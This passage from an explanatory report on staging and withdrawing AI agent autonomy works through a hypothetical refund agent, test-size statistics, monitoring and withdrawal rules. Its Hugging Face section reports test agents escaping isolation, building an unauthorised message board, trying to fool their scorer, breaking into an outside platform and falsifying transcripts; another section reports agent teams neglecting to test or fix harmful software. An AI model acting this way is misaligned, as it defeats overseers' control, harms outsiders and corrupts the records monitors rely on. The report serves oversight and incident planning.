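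IMDA recommends starting with trained or experienced users, more secure tools and lower-risk internal systems. A retailer can't train its customers, but it can start with easy cases, such as unopened items that the warehouse has already scanned. These are the safest cases to start with, but they make the agent look better than it will on ordinary requests. Before the full Stage 3, the retailer should have the agent handle a random tenth of all the small refunds that the agent will later pay alone. Staff can process the rest as before, so the retailer can fairly compare the agent's results with theirs.

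Singapore's GovTech limited users, tools and systems in the first phase of its coding agent rollout. It added a third agent, Claude Code, in April 2026. In the second phase, it is connecting the agents to the design tool Figma first and to other tools, such as GitLab, later, depending on demand and risk.

In the first phase, GovTech also trialled a way for developers to reach approved tools from inside a sealed-off software container, and testers attacked the safeguards to check that they worked. Developers found the set-up too cumbersome, so GovTech replaced it with the coding agents' own sealed-off environments and, where available, an outside company's gateway. This probably made the agents easier to use, but the attack tests were on the old design, and IMDA doesn't mention whether GovTech repeated them on the new one.

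### When evidence stops applying

Test results describe an agent as it was on the day of the test. Hsu and colleagues would identify each deployment by its model version, surrounding software, tools, credentials, operating environment, responsible owner, and when that configuration was in force. A claim about a deployment would expire on a set date or at the first material change, whichever comes first. They distinguish between changes that void a claim, changes that require a partial retest, and changes that have no effect.

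IMDA likewise advises organisations to define in advance what triggers a review. Its triggers include new models and tools, a different business setting, worse performance and new legal requirements. A small change to the agent's instructions may need only a light review, while a new model or more autonomy may need a full one.

The table applies this advice to the invented refund agent.

| Change | Evidence in doubt | What the retailer repeats |
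|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model | Everything that depends on the model's judgement | Tests on its own cases, repeated runs, attacks and a short period in shadow mode |
| The agent gets access to a courier's system | Results on tool use and attacks | Whole-run tests with the new tool, and attacks through it |
| The shop starts selling furniture | None for existing products, but there is none yet for furniture | Tests on furniture returns, which staff decide in the meantime |
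| A second agent starts paying customers | Tests of the refund agent alone | Tests of both agents together |
| Someone rewords the instructions | Possibly very little | A fixed set of cases that covers every type of refund |

Evidence about controls outside the model, such as the payment system's $100 cap, stays valid longer. A retailer that relies more on such limits has less to retest when the vendor updates its product.

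Shared platforms can make many claims expire at once. Several large banks let staff build their own agents on a common platform, and Hsu and colleagues point out that one overly broad set of credentials could affect every agent built there. They propose a separate claim for the platform about the most that any agent on it can do. If that claim proved false, the claims for all the platform's agents would be void too.

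### Teams of agents need their own tests

A good record for one agent may not carry over to a team, even if every agent in the team uses the same model. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine agents, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient. Meeting the safety goal would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the two. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the team's software had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models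 and five or less with the remaining two.

On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points. The other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A deployer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the strength of its model or from its results on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. Across the five models, the single agent scored an average of 24 points higher than the team, but the difference fell to four points after the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours. This suggests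 that the behaviours caused much of the gap but doesn't prove it, because the researchers observed them and didn't assign them at random. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

The researchers then tried to close the gap. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with two of the models.

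The best remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the work. On the sepsis task, this raised the average score by 32 points over the ordinary team. It was also the most reliable remedy on the news task, although one model's team still scored eight points below the single agent.

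All the models came from Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, and the tasks forced a conflict between safety and business goals. Teams with easier goals may show smaller gaps. In another test with consulting proposals, the gap was clear for the oldest model and smaller for most of the others.

The retailer's refund agent and goodwill agent may each treat the total paid to a customer as the other's responsibility. Besides testing the agents together, the retailer should make one of them, or preferably a person, responsible for the total. It should also have the payment system enforce a joint limit per order, which works even if neither agent notices the problem.

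### The evidence for the refund agent's gate

Before Stage 3, the retailer's executive could ask for a file with the following contents. All the figures are invented.

| Evidence | What the file contains | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Model version, tools, permissions and controls; refunds of up to $100 paid alone, at most 2,250 a day | Matches the running system |
| Supplier's documents | Known weaknesses, test conditions and a promise to announce changes | No undisclosed change of model since the tests |
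| Own cases | 500 past requests, half of them kept secret from the vendor, with payments and procedure both checked | At most 1.25% wrongly paid; valid refusals within their own limit |
| Repeated runs | 20 runs of each case, grouped by type of refund | Types with inconsistent results stay at Stage 2 |
| Attacks | Hidden instructions, split payments, requests for other customers' data | No payment above the cap and no leaked data |
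| Shadow mode | Two weeks of live requests, with disagreements settled and some agreements checked | At most 1.25% wrongly paid |
| Supervised pilot | All wrong proposals, including those that staff stopped | At most 1.25% of proposals |
| Agents together | Refund and goodwill agents run on the same customers | At most $100 per order paid without approval by both combined |
| Controls | Tests of the cap, the hourly stop and the shutdown procedure | All work without the agent's cooperation |
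| Limited release | A random tenth of eligible small refunds, compared with those that staff process | Losses in line with the earlier tests |
| Expiry | An end date and a list of changes that require new tests | A named person checks both |

The executive would approve the limited release based on the other ten items, and would approve the full Stage 3 only after adding the results of that release.

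## How much evidence is enough?

The evidence file for the invented refund agent allows at most 1.25% of small refunds to be wrong, but an agent can meet that limit in a test by luck. If it wrongly pays five of 500 test refunds, its measured error rate is 1%, but its true rate could be as high as 2.1%. That would cost the retailer about $1,500 a day, more than the $900 it tolerates. A larger test narrows the range of plausible true rates, and the retailer can calculate the size it needs before running the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends that AI developers also calculate test size beforehand, so that they know which claims a clean result would support.

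### A clean record

Suppose the vendor has improved the agent, and the retailer tightens its tolerance for Stage 3 to one wrong refund per 1,000. At 1,800 small refunds a day, errors at that rate would cost about $72 a day. The simplest test is whether the agent can process a long series of refunds without an error.

If p is the probability of an error on each refund, the agent gets one refund right with probability 1 − p and n independent refunds right with probability (1 − p)^n. Even a bad agent will sometimes produce a clean record, so the retailer has to decide how often it can accept being fooled. At the usual confidence level of 95%, it accepts a 5% chance:

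(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

After n cases without an error, the retailer can therefore rule out error rates above about 3/n. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 cases without an error.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for estimating the highest plausible risk of a side effect that nobody saw in the trials.

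*CORE-RL* (2026), which presents a method for certifying software trained by trial and error, treats the tolerance and the confidence level as separate choices. The tolerance is the highest error rate the retailer will accept, and the confidence level describes how well the test guards against an agent passing by luck. At 95% confidence, an agent with an error rate above the tolerance passes at most 5% of the time. The confidence level is not the probability that the agent is good enough. Raising it to 99% with the same tolerance would require about 4,600 clean cases.

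A short clean record proves very little about an agent's failure rate. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, apply the formula to the common practice of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. Ten clean cases can't rule out a true failure rate as high as 25.9%. An agent would need 29 clean cases to meet a tolerance of 10%, 59 for 5% and 149 for 2%. Taneja and Weber have a commercial interest because they sell a system that controls agents' actions, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

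### When the agent makes an error

If the agent makes one error in 3,000 refunds, it fails, even though its observed error rate is only a third of the 0.1% tolerance. The retailer calculates the upper limit as the error rate that would produce one error or none in 3,000 refunds only 5% of the time. That limit is about 0.16%, which is above the tolerance. With one error in about 4,740 refunds, the limit falls to 0.1% and the agent passes.

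The retailer can plan from the start to allow a few errors. The last column below gives the chance that a good agent passes. A good agent here makes one error in 2,000 refunds, half the tolerated rate.

| Errors allowed | Refunds needed | Chance that the good agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |

All four tests protect the retailer equally well from a bad agent. The smallest is quick, but the good agent fails it almost four times out of five. A retailer with plenty of cases should therefore choose a larger test that allows some errors.

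### Errors that nobody notices

A report of "no errors" usually means that nobody found any. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm in a study before drawing conclusions from a count of zero.

If reviewers catch only 80% of errors, an agent that makes one error per 1,000 refunds will appear to make 0.8. The retailer therefore needs about 3,750 clean cases instead of 3,000 (3,000 ÷ 0.8). It would need 5,000 at the 60% catch rate in Yan's experiment, and more than 21,000 at the 14% rate in Anthropic's.

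The catch rate is also uncertain, because the retailer estimates it from planted errors. If staff catch 80 of 100 planted errors, their true rate could be as low as 72%, so a cautious retailer would ask for about 4,150 clean refunds.

### Cases that resemble one another

The formula also requires independent cases, meaning that the result of one refund doesn't help predict another. But real refunds come in groups that fall under the same rule. If the agent misunderstands the returns rule for headphones, it will probably get many headphone refunds wrong. If it understands the rule, the twentieth correct headphone refund adds little to what the retailer learned from the first few.

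Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Kish's work of 1965:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases in each group, and ρ (rho) is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between groups. If ρ is 0, the cases can be treated as independent. If ρ is 1, all the cases in a group succeed or fail together, so each group counts as one case.

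Suppose the refunds come in groups of 20 similar cases and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the retailer needs 2.9 times as many clean refunds, or about 8,700. If reviewers also catch only 80% of errors, the retailer needs roughly 10,900.

Measured design effects vary enormously:

- In Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, where agents' tasks included applying a refund policy, the design effect was between 1.00 and 1.16.
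- In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, ρ was 0.258 in groups of 20. The design effect was 5.9, so 2,400 responses carried as much information as 407 independent ones.
- In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test on industrial maintenance, many questions came from the same underlying rule. Average ρ was about 0.9, the design effect was about 40, and the whole test was worth only about 130 independent questions.

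The retailer should expect a high ρ when it runs the same case repeatedly. It plans to run 500 cases 20 times each, but if ρ is 0.9, the 10,000 results provide only as much evidence as about 550 independent cases. Repeated runs are useful for finding inconsistent behaviour, but they add little to the effective sample size.

The retailer can't estimate ρ from a clean record, because a record with no errors can't show whether errors cluster. It has to use earlier tests in which the agent made mistakes. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) also notes that the correction doesn't give an exact guarantee, and that one dataset can have different effective sizes for different questions. In one experiment, the same 1,000 rows were worth about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. A ρ measured on customer satisfaction scores would therefore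 be a poor substitute for one measured on wrong payments.

### Stopping at a good moment

All these numbers apply when the retailer fixes the size of the test in advance. In practice, a team tends to watch a dashboard and ask for approval when the results look good. A bad agent's record goes up and down by chance, so every look gives the team another opportunity to see it at a high point.

Suppose the retailer plans to test the agent on 3,000 refunds and allow no errors. The agent makes one error, so the team extends the test to 4,740 refunds, where one error is allowed. An agent with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000 would pass each test on its own only 5% of the time. If the team can extend the first test, that agent passes 7.6% of the time, and a further extension to 6,300 refunds with two errors allowed raises this to 9.4%.

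Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, describe the same problem in A/B tests, in which companies compare two versions of a web page. Checking the results continuously can more than double the false positive rate within 10,000 observations, and the rate reaches 100% if the test can run indefinitely. Because stopping early saves time and money, they don't blame people for checking, and instead propose a statistical method that stays valid however often people check the results.

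Requiring a long unbroken run doesn't solve the problem. If the retailer waits for 3,000 clean refunds in a row and restarts the count after each error, all but the worst agents will eventually pass. An agent with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000 would need 19,000 refunds on average, or 11 days. One with twice that error rate would pass in less than four months on average. Taneja and Weber's system restarts its count in this way. By their own figures, an agent that fails 5% of the time would get the required 59 clean approvals in a row after an average of 392 attempts.

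One solution is to set the rules and then not change them. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of how companies can qualify agents for deployment, chose its thresholds on one set of cases and froze them before using a separate set of 375.

The alternative is a sequential test, which accounts for repeated looks at the data. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a general version that includes a test Abraham Wald published in 1945. To use Wald's test, the retailer chooses an unacceptable error rate, one in 1,000, and a rate it hopes for, such as one in 10,000. The agent starts with a score of 1.

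1. After each correct refund, the retailer multiplies the score by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009.
2. After each wrong refund, it multiplies the score by 0.0001/0.001, which divides it by ten.
3. The agent passes if the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 5%.

A flawless agent passes after about 3,330 refunds, 330 more than in the fixed test. Each error means it needs another 2,560 correct refunds to pass. But the retailer can check the results after every refund and stop whenever it likes, because an agent with an unacceptable error rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A poor choice of the hoped-for rate slows the test but doesn't raise that 5% limit. When Bhardwaj and colleagues varied the equivalent setting, the average number of tasks needed to pass ranged from 15 to 404.

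In a simulated survey experiment, *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) compared a sequential method with a conventional test, checking the results after every ten respondents from 100 to 2,500. The conventional test produced far too many false positives, while the sequential method's false positive rate stayed below 5%.

A sequential test still needs a correction for similar cases. Its 5% limit on the chance of passing an unacceptable agent holds only if such an agent has at least a one-in-1,000 chance of error on each new refund, whatever happened on the earlier ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an extreme example in which a system either always succeeds or always fails, with equal probability. The test passes that system half the time.

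### Days of volume, months of variety

For common errors, a busy retailer reaches these counts quickly.

| Evidence for a tolerance of one in 1,000 | Refunds | Days at 1,800 a day |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 3,000 | 1.7 |
| No errors noticed by reviewers who catch 80% | 3,750 | 2.1 |
| One error, allowed for in advance | 4,740 | 2.6 |
| No errors in groups of 20 similar cases, ρ = 0.1 | 8,700 | 4.8 |
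| No errors noticed, with both corrections | 10,900 | 6.1 |

A perfect week in March doesn't include the holiday rush or the January returns of unwanted gifts, and it may also lack a product recall or a determined fraudster. Kaur treats a test's size and its resemblance to real use as separate requirements, and adding more refunds from the same week improves only the size. The retailer would learn more from 10,900 refunds drawn at random over three months than from the same number in six days.

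It may also want separate evidence for each type of refund. If international returns make up 1% of small refunds, the agent handles 18 a day and needs 167 days to collect 3,000. During that time, staff can keep approving international returns while the agent pays the common types on its own.

Each separate test is another chance for the agent to pass when it shouldn't. If the retailer tests ten types at 95% confidence and the agent's error rate is exactly at the limit for all of them, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. For an organisation with 100 such tests, Taneja and Weber put the chance at 99.4%. The retailer can keep the overall risk at 5% by allowing only a 0.5% chance of a false pass for each type, but each type then needs about 5,300 clean refunds instead of 3,000.

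### Rare disasters

Suppose the retailer also wants evidence that a much worse failure, such as the agent sending its whole customer database to a stranger, happens less than once in a million refunds. By the rule of three, it would need 3 million refunds without that failure. At 1,800 refunds a day, that takes 4.6 years, and the vendor will have replaced the model several times by then.

Even that rate might not satisfy the retailer. The agent would handle 657,000 small refunds a year, so a one-in-a-million chance of the disaster on each refund would mean a 48% chance of it within a year. To show that the yearly chance is at most 1%, the retailer would need almost 300 years of clean refunds.

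The classic statement of this problem is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, which calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than this, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

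That is the best case, because it assumes nobody dies. To show that the cars' death rate is 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Rates of more common events take less driving to measure. The same fleet could show in about two months that its reported injury rate is no worse than human drivers', provided it causes no injuries. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety".

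A larger fleet can gather the evidence sooner. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, notes that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks. Similarly, 100 retailers using the same refund agent could process 3 million refunds in 17 days. But their returns policies, tools and permissions would differ, so the combined record would not describe any single retailer's agent. Collecting the evidence this way would also expose all the retailers' customers to the danger the retailers want to rule out.

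For some rare failures, attacking a system deliberately is more informative than waiting for the failure to occur. In Kaur's illustrative example, testers succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt is then as informative as about 4,400 ordinary test prompts aimed at a harm that occurs once in 1,000 tries. But this comparison depends on knowing how well the attack distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones, which is difficult for a failure that nobody has seen.

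Attackers can also try again. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous task in several steps. Suppose there are four steps, and the agent fails ten separate tests of each. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, those 40 failed tests show, at 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task is at most 1% over 169 attempts at individual steps. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the same 1% limit holds for only ten attempts. A fraudster who can save a stolen order number and return tomorrow is closer to the second case. Both limits assume the agent is no more capable in real use than in the tests, which the tests don't check.

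No practical track record can rule out a rare disaster, so the retailer has to limit the damage through permissions. For example, the rule that the agent can open only one order at a time holds whatever the agent's error rate.

Taneja and Weber build this principle into their system. Of its 33 types of action, 13 always need a person's approval, including deleting a code repository, changing access rights and using stored passwords. In their view, "no clean record makes an unrecoverable action recoverable." Small refunds are irreversible too, but the retailer can plan for a $40 loss in a way it can't plan for a leaked database.

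Not every deployer has this option, since any car on a public road could hit someone. For self-driving cars, Kalra and Paddock recommend simulations, pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in, and they accept that some uncertainty will remain. Kalra adds that overly strict standards might prevent the wide deployment that would show how safe the cars are.

### Are the numbers too precise?

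A figure such as 8,700 is less exact than it looks, because the retailer guessed ρ and assumed that next month's refunds will resemble this month's. If ρ could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.3, the number of clean refunds needed ranges from about 4,100 to 20,000. An executive who reads only "8,700 clean cases, 95% confidence" may mistake the estimate for a guarantee.

A cautious bound can also mislead when someone uses it as a forecast. After 3,000 clean refunds, the upper limit on the error rate is one in 1,000, or $72 a day. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every error rate as equally likely gives an expected rate of about one in 3,000, or $24 a day. If the retailer budgets for $72, it may keep the work with staff who make more mistakes than the agent. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) make this objection in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, arguing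 that it is "better to be candid than conservative". They recommend including what people already know, which for the retailer might be the agent's record at similar shops. At a gate, however, a team eager to launch may choose optimistic starting assumptions.

These are good reasons to give a range and explain the assumptions, but not to omit the number. An executive who lets the agent pay refunds on its own after "a few good weeks" has accepted some error rate, but nobody can tell what it is. Once the retailer writes down its tolerance, confidence level, catch rate and ρ, an auditor can dispute any of them and redo the calculation. The executive might approve Stage 3 after 5,000 clean refunds, judging that ρ is probably nearer 0.03 than 0.1. If the agent's first errors then arrive in clusters, the retailer will know that its assumption about ρ was wrong.

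## When should autonomy be withdrawn, and how?

In Stage 3, the hypothetical retailer's agent pays small refunds on its own, and some of the assumptions behind its approval may prove wrong. NIST's framework calls for monitoring after launch (MANAGE 4.1) and a way to switch a system off (MANAGE 2.4), but the retailer has to decide which monitoring results justify withdrawing autonomy. It should decide this before the launch, while nobody is yet used to the savings.

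### What to watch after a gate

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) divides monitoring into six categories. The report, which NIST published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops that NIST held in April and May 2025. The last column of the table applies the categories to the invented refund agent.

| Category | Question | A reading for the refund agent |
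|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of sampled refunds that it wrongly paid |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Late payment confirmations |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent and useful to people? | Complaints, and how quickly monitors notice a fault |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Attempts to open other customers' orders |
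| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Refusals that break consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | Groups of customers whom it refuses more often |

The report lists difficulties that practitioners described but doesn't recommend a method. Several would affect the retailer. The correct answers needed to judge a system's output are often late, expensive or unavailable. If the agent refunds a parcel that never came back, for example, the retailer may not find out until its next stock count. Companies also keep logs in many systems, so staff may have to combine logs from three or four to reconstruct one refund.

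One workshop participant warned that only unhappy people tend to answer automatic surveys. Refund appeals have a similar bias. Customers may appeal when the agent refuses a valid request, but they will rarely complain when it overpays them, so appeals provide almost no evidence of wrong payments.

Participants wanted "deviation thresholds", meaning limits on how far a system may move from its normal performance before someone reviews or corrects it. They were also unclear about the plan for responding to an anomaly once monitoring had detected it. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" A company that hasn't answered these questions can monitor a faulty agent closely and still leave it running.

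### From a reading to an action

Some readings trigger action within seconds, as with the automatic stop at $6,000 an hour. But that stop won't detect a gradual decline in the agent's judgement. If the share of wrong refunds rises from 1% to 3%, the hourly total will look almost normal.

Someone has to check individual cases to detect that decline. Suppose the retailer continues its daily blind check of 50 small refunds, or 350 a week. It could return the agent to Stage 2, where staff approve every payment, if a week's sample contains eight or more wrong payments.

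| True share of wrong payments | Average daily loss | Errors expected in 350 cases | Chance of eight or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $720 | 3.5 | 3% |
| 1.5% | $1,080 | 5.25 | 16% |
| 3% | $2,160 | 10.5 | 82% |

If the agent still performs as it did at the gate, the test would raise a false alarm once or twice a year. It would usually catch a rise in the error rate to 3% within a week, although the agent would have wrongly paid about $15,000 by then. A rise to 1.5% also breaks the retailer's $900 daily tolerance, but the weekly test would miss it five times out of six. The retailer should also check each quarter's total, which would be about 46 errors at a 1% error rate and 68 at 1.5%.

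A lower threshold would catch more faults but cause more false alarms. At one minute per refund, having staff approve all 1,800 small refunds costs $750 a day, so a false alarm that takes a week to clear costs $5,250. A rise in the error rate from 1% to 3% costs an extra $1,440 a day, so after four days it has cost more than the false alarm. This is a reason to demand less evidence for withdrawing autonomy than for granting it. The retailer needed thousands of cases to justify Stage 3, but eight errors are enough to suspend it while someone investigates.

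### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity tasks in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and, in most cases, from one another.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their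 task.

METR's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or response. The main sources on those are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI released the same day.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use a message board and saw agents go online without permission | The leaders who handled the July response didn't know how significant this was |
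| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the test didn't have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity made a shared service unavailable | OpenAI took the service offline, removed credentials and began blocking known weaknesses |
| 7–8 July | Tests resumed, and agents regained internet access and set up a new board | None at the time |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity |
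| 19–20 July | An alert revealed a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face |

OpenAI had software that monitors models' reasoning, but it didn't run on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the calculation is favorable to OpenAI because OpenAI improved the software knowing what the agents had done. An alert also wouldn't have helped if staff had again decided to let the test continue.

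In June, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also developing a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. The retailer could adopt the 30-minute rule. At Stage 3, its agent pays out about $1,500 in half an hour, which the retailer can afford while staff investigate.

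The incident also showed that a monitor can't always trust the agents' records. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The changes it saw were small tests, but it couldn't rule out having missed more extensive ones. METR used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The retailer's staff should therefore check refunds against the payment system's ledger, which the refund agent can't edit, rather than the agent's account of what it paid.

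OpenAI was testing the models' ability to attack computer systems and had removed some of the safeguards found in its customers' versions, so these events don't predict how a refund agent will behave. But they suggest that an agent may look for ways around its limits when it keeps trying to do something impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The retailer can have its agent pass a refund to staff after three failed attempts and can treat a rise in these handoffs as a warning.

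### Ten practices for agent incidents

In October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued guidance on such incidents. The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), lists ten voluntary practices in five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Prepare the organisation and its staff |
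| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check and protect the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly |

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) points out that they particularly concern models that aren't yet on the market and models with reduced safeguards. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls them the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments where developers test models. The agencies say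 the practices "may also apply to deployers" of such agents. A retailer with a narrow refund agent is at most a marginal part of that audience, but much of the advice suits it.

The agencies recommend setting a policy for how to respond to defined scenarios and enforcing it automatically. They also recommend scoring incidents by severity, running drills, and building ways to block or terminate an agent quickly. Deployers should assume that capable agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes, such as a forgotten payment key.

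The agencies' definition of a "control incident" is too narrow to serve as the retailer's trigger. It covers cases in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. If an attacker tricks an agent with planted text, the agencies count the resulting action as instructed, so it isn't the primary cause of a control incident. The retailer loses the same $100 either way and should stop the agent in both cases. The agencies' term "near-miss" is more useful. If the payment system blocks the agent's attempt to pay $400 alone, the retailer loses no money but still has reason to investigate.

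Practice 7, which applies before an agent resumes, addresses the mistake OpenAI made in early July. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about, rebuilt the shared service and resumed its tests. These fixes didn't establish that the environment could contain the agents, which then got out through a different weakness.

Suppose the retailer's refund agent pays 30 customers twice because payment confirmations arrive late, and the vendor makes the agent wait longer for them. To verify the repair, testers would delay confirmations in a copy of the system and check that each customer receives one payment. They would then try to cause double payments in other ways, such as by sending two messages about the same order or involving the goodwill agent. Strengthening containment would mean making the payment system reject a second refund for any order, whatever the agent requests.

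On 2 November 2026, NIST published IR 8621, the report of a May workshop attended by more than 400 people. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the remaining work includes updating the agency's general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents, improving monitoring and evidence collection, and clarifying how developers, deployers and users share responsibility. The retailer can't wait for that work to be finished. If its agent misbehaves at 2 a.m., the retailer needs to know whether the vendor will answer the phone, who may preserve the model's logs, and who tells customers.

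Slides from the workshop, NIST's *AI Incident Management*, describe two planned lines of work. One concerns cyberattacks on AI systems, and the other covers misuse and malfunction, with a focus on harm to national security and public safety. A refund agent that misreads a returns policy doesn't fit well into either, so NIST's priorities may not include incidents like the retailer's.

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises NIST's guidance for leaving victims exposed. The agencies do recommend coordinating with affected parties and creating a channel through which outsiders can report incidents. But both steps depend on the organisation whose agents caused the harm, and it may be the last to find out. Hugging Face had stopped the activity and begun its own investigation before OpenAI made contact. It had also disclosed the intrusion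 publicly on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. The agents also reached other outsiders, including a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The criticism is therefore strongest on detection. Guidance for an agent's operator does little to help a victim who has to recognise the attack alone. In the retailer's case, the outsiders are mostly customers. If the agent refunds a fraudster who used a stolen order number, the real customer may later be told that the order has already been refunded. A withdrawal rule should include finding and compensating these customers, and the retailer should give them a way to reach a person while the agent is switched off.

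### Pausing, reducing and retiring

Pausing an agent means temporarily stopping it from acting. It is the right response when the cause of a problem is unknown or when more harm could follow within minutes. The retailer keeps the agent's configuration and logs for investigators to examine.

Reducing the agent's permissions lets it keep working within tighter limits. The retailer could lower the payment cap to $50, return only headphone refunds to Stage 2, or return everything to Stage 2. This works when staff know where the fault lies and can still rely on the rest of the system. It would be a poor response to a stolen credential, because the thief might still be able to use the remaining permissions.

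Retiring an agent is permanent. The retailer cancels the agent's credentials, disconnects it from other systems, keeps records that may be needed for disputes, and moves the work elsewhere. Even an agent that has never caused an incident can stop serving its purpose and need to be retired, for example if staff spend more time investigating its alarms than they once spent on refunds.

### A withdrawal rule for Stage 3

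A usable rule for withdrawing autonomy has five parts: what triggers it, who may invoke it, what the agent falls back to, what happens to unfinished work, and what conditions must be met before autonomy is restored. The table gives the first three for the hypothetical refund agent.

| Trigger | Who or what acts | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The next payment would take the hour's total above $6,000 | Payment system, automatically | Pause: no payments by the agent |
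| The agent tries to open an unrelated order or to pay outside its limits | Payment gateway, automatically | Pause, with its credentials suspended |
| A severe alert that nobody can show to be false within 30 minutes | Monitor on duty, or the system if nobody answers | Pause |
| The vendor changes the model without notice | Payment gateway, automatically | Stage 2 until the agent passes new tests |
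| Three wrong payments of the same type in a week's sample | Monitor on duty | Stage 2 for that type of refund |
| Eight wrong payments in a week's sample | Head of customer service | Stage 2 for all refunds |
| Three withdrawals within a year | Executive who approved Stage 3 | Decision on whether to retire the agent |

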